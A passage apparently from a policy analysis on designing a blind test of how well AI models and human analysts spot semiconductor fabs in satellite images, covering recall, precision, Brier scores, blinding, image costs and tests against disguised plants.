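Recall and precision need a cut-off, which the organisers should fix in advance, such as counting any site rated above 50 per cent as flagged. If a participant flagged 180 of the 200 fabs and 30 of the 600 other sites, recall would be 90 per cent and precision 86 per cent. Precision would be far lower in a national search, because fabs make up a quarter of the test sites but a much smaller share of sites nationwide.

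Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Of the sites an analyst rates 90 per cent likely to be fabs, about 90 per cent should be fabs. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell fabs from other sites. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a fab, 0 for anything else), so lower is better. If an analyst gives 90 per cent to 50 sites and only 35 are fabs, the score for those sites is 0.25, the same as for answering 50 per cent every time. Answering 70 per cent, the actual share of fabs, would have scored 0.21.

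The test has to be blind for the AI models as well. A model may have learned from captioned pictures of well-known fabs, and a human analyst may recognise TSMC's campus. The organisers should remove coordinates and company signs, ask participants whether they recognise each site, and include plants built after the models' training data ended. They should also recruit analysts with varying experience, since FAS describes image interpretation as a skill that newcomers may find hard to acquire.

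The cost would be modest by arms control standards. FAS gives commercial image prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. A sharp 4-square-kilometre image of each of the 800 sites would cost $48,000 in total at the lowest price and $960,000 at $300 per square kilometre. The organisers could make the coarser versions from the same images and check a sample against real Sentinel-2 data. Each analyst would need 200 hours at 15 minutes a site.

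Such a test would still overstate recall for hidden fabs, because the owners of the plants in it had little reason to disguise them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment of data centres is under-investigated, and the same is true of fabs. A separate team could edit the images of 50 fabs to remove gas columns, cover exhaust stacks or make the main building look like a warehouse. If recall on those sites fell from 90 to 60 per cent, the 30-point drop would exceed the margin of error of about 14 points and show that the disguises had worked.
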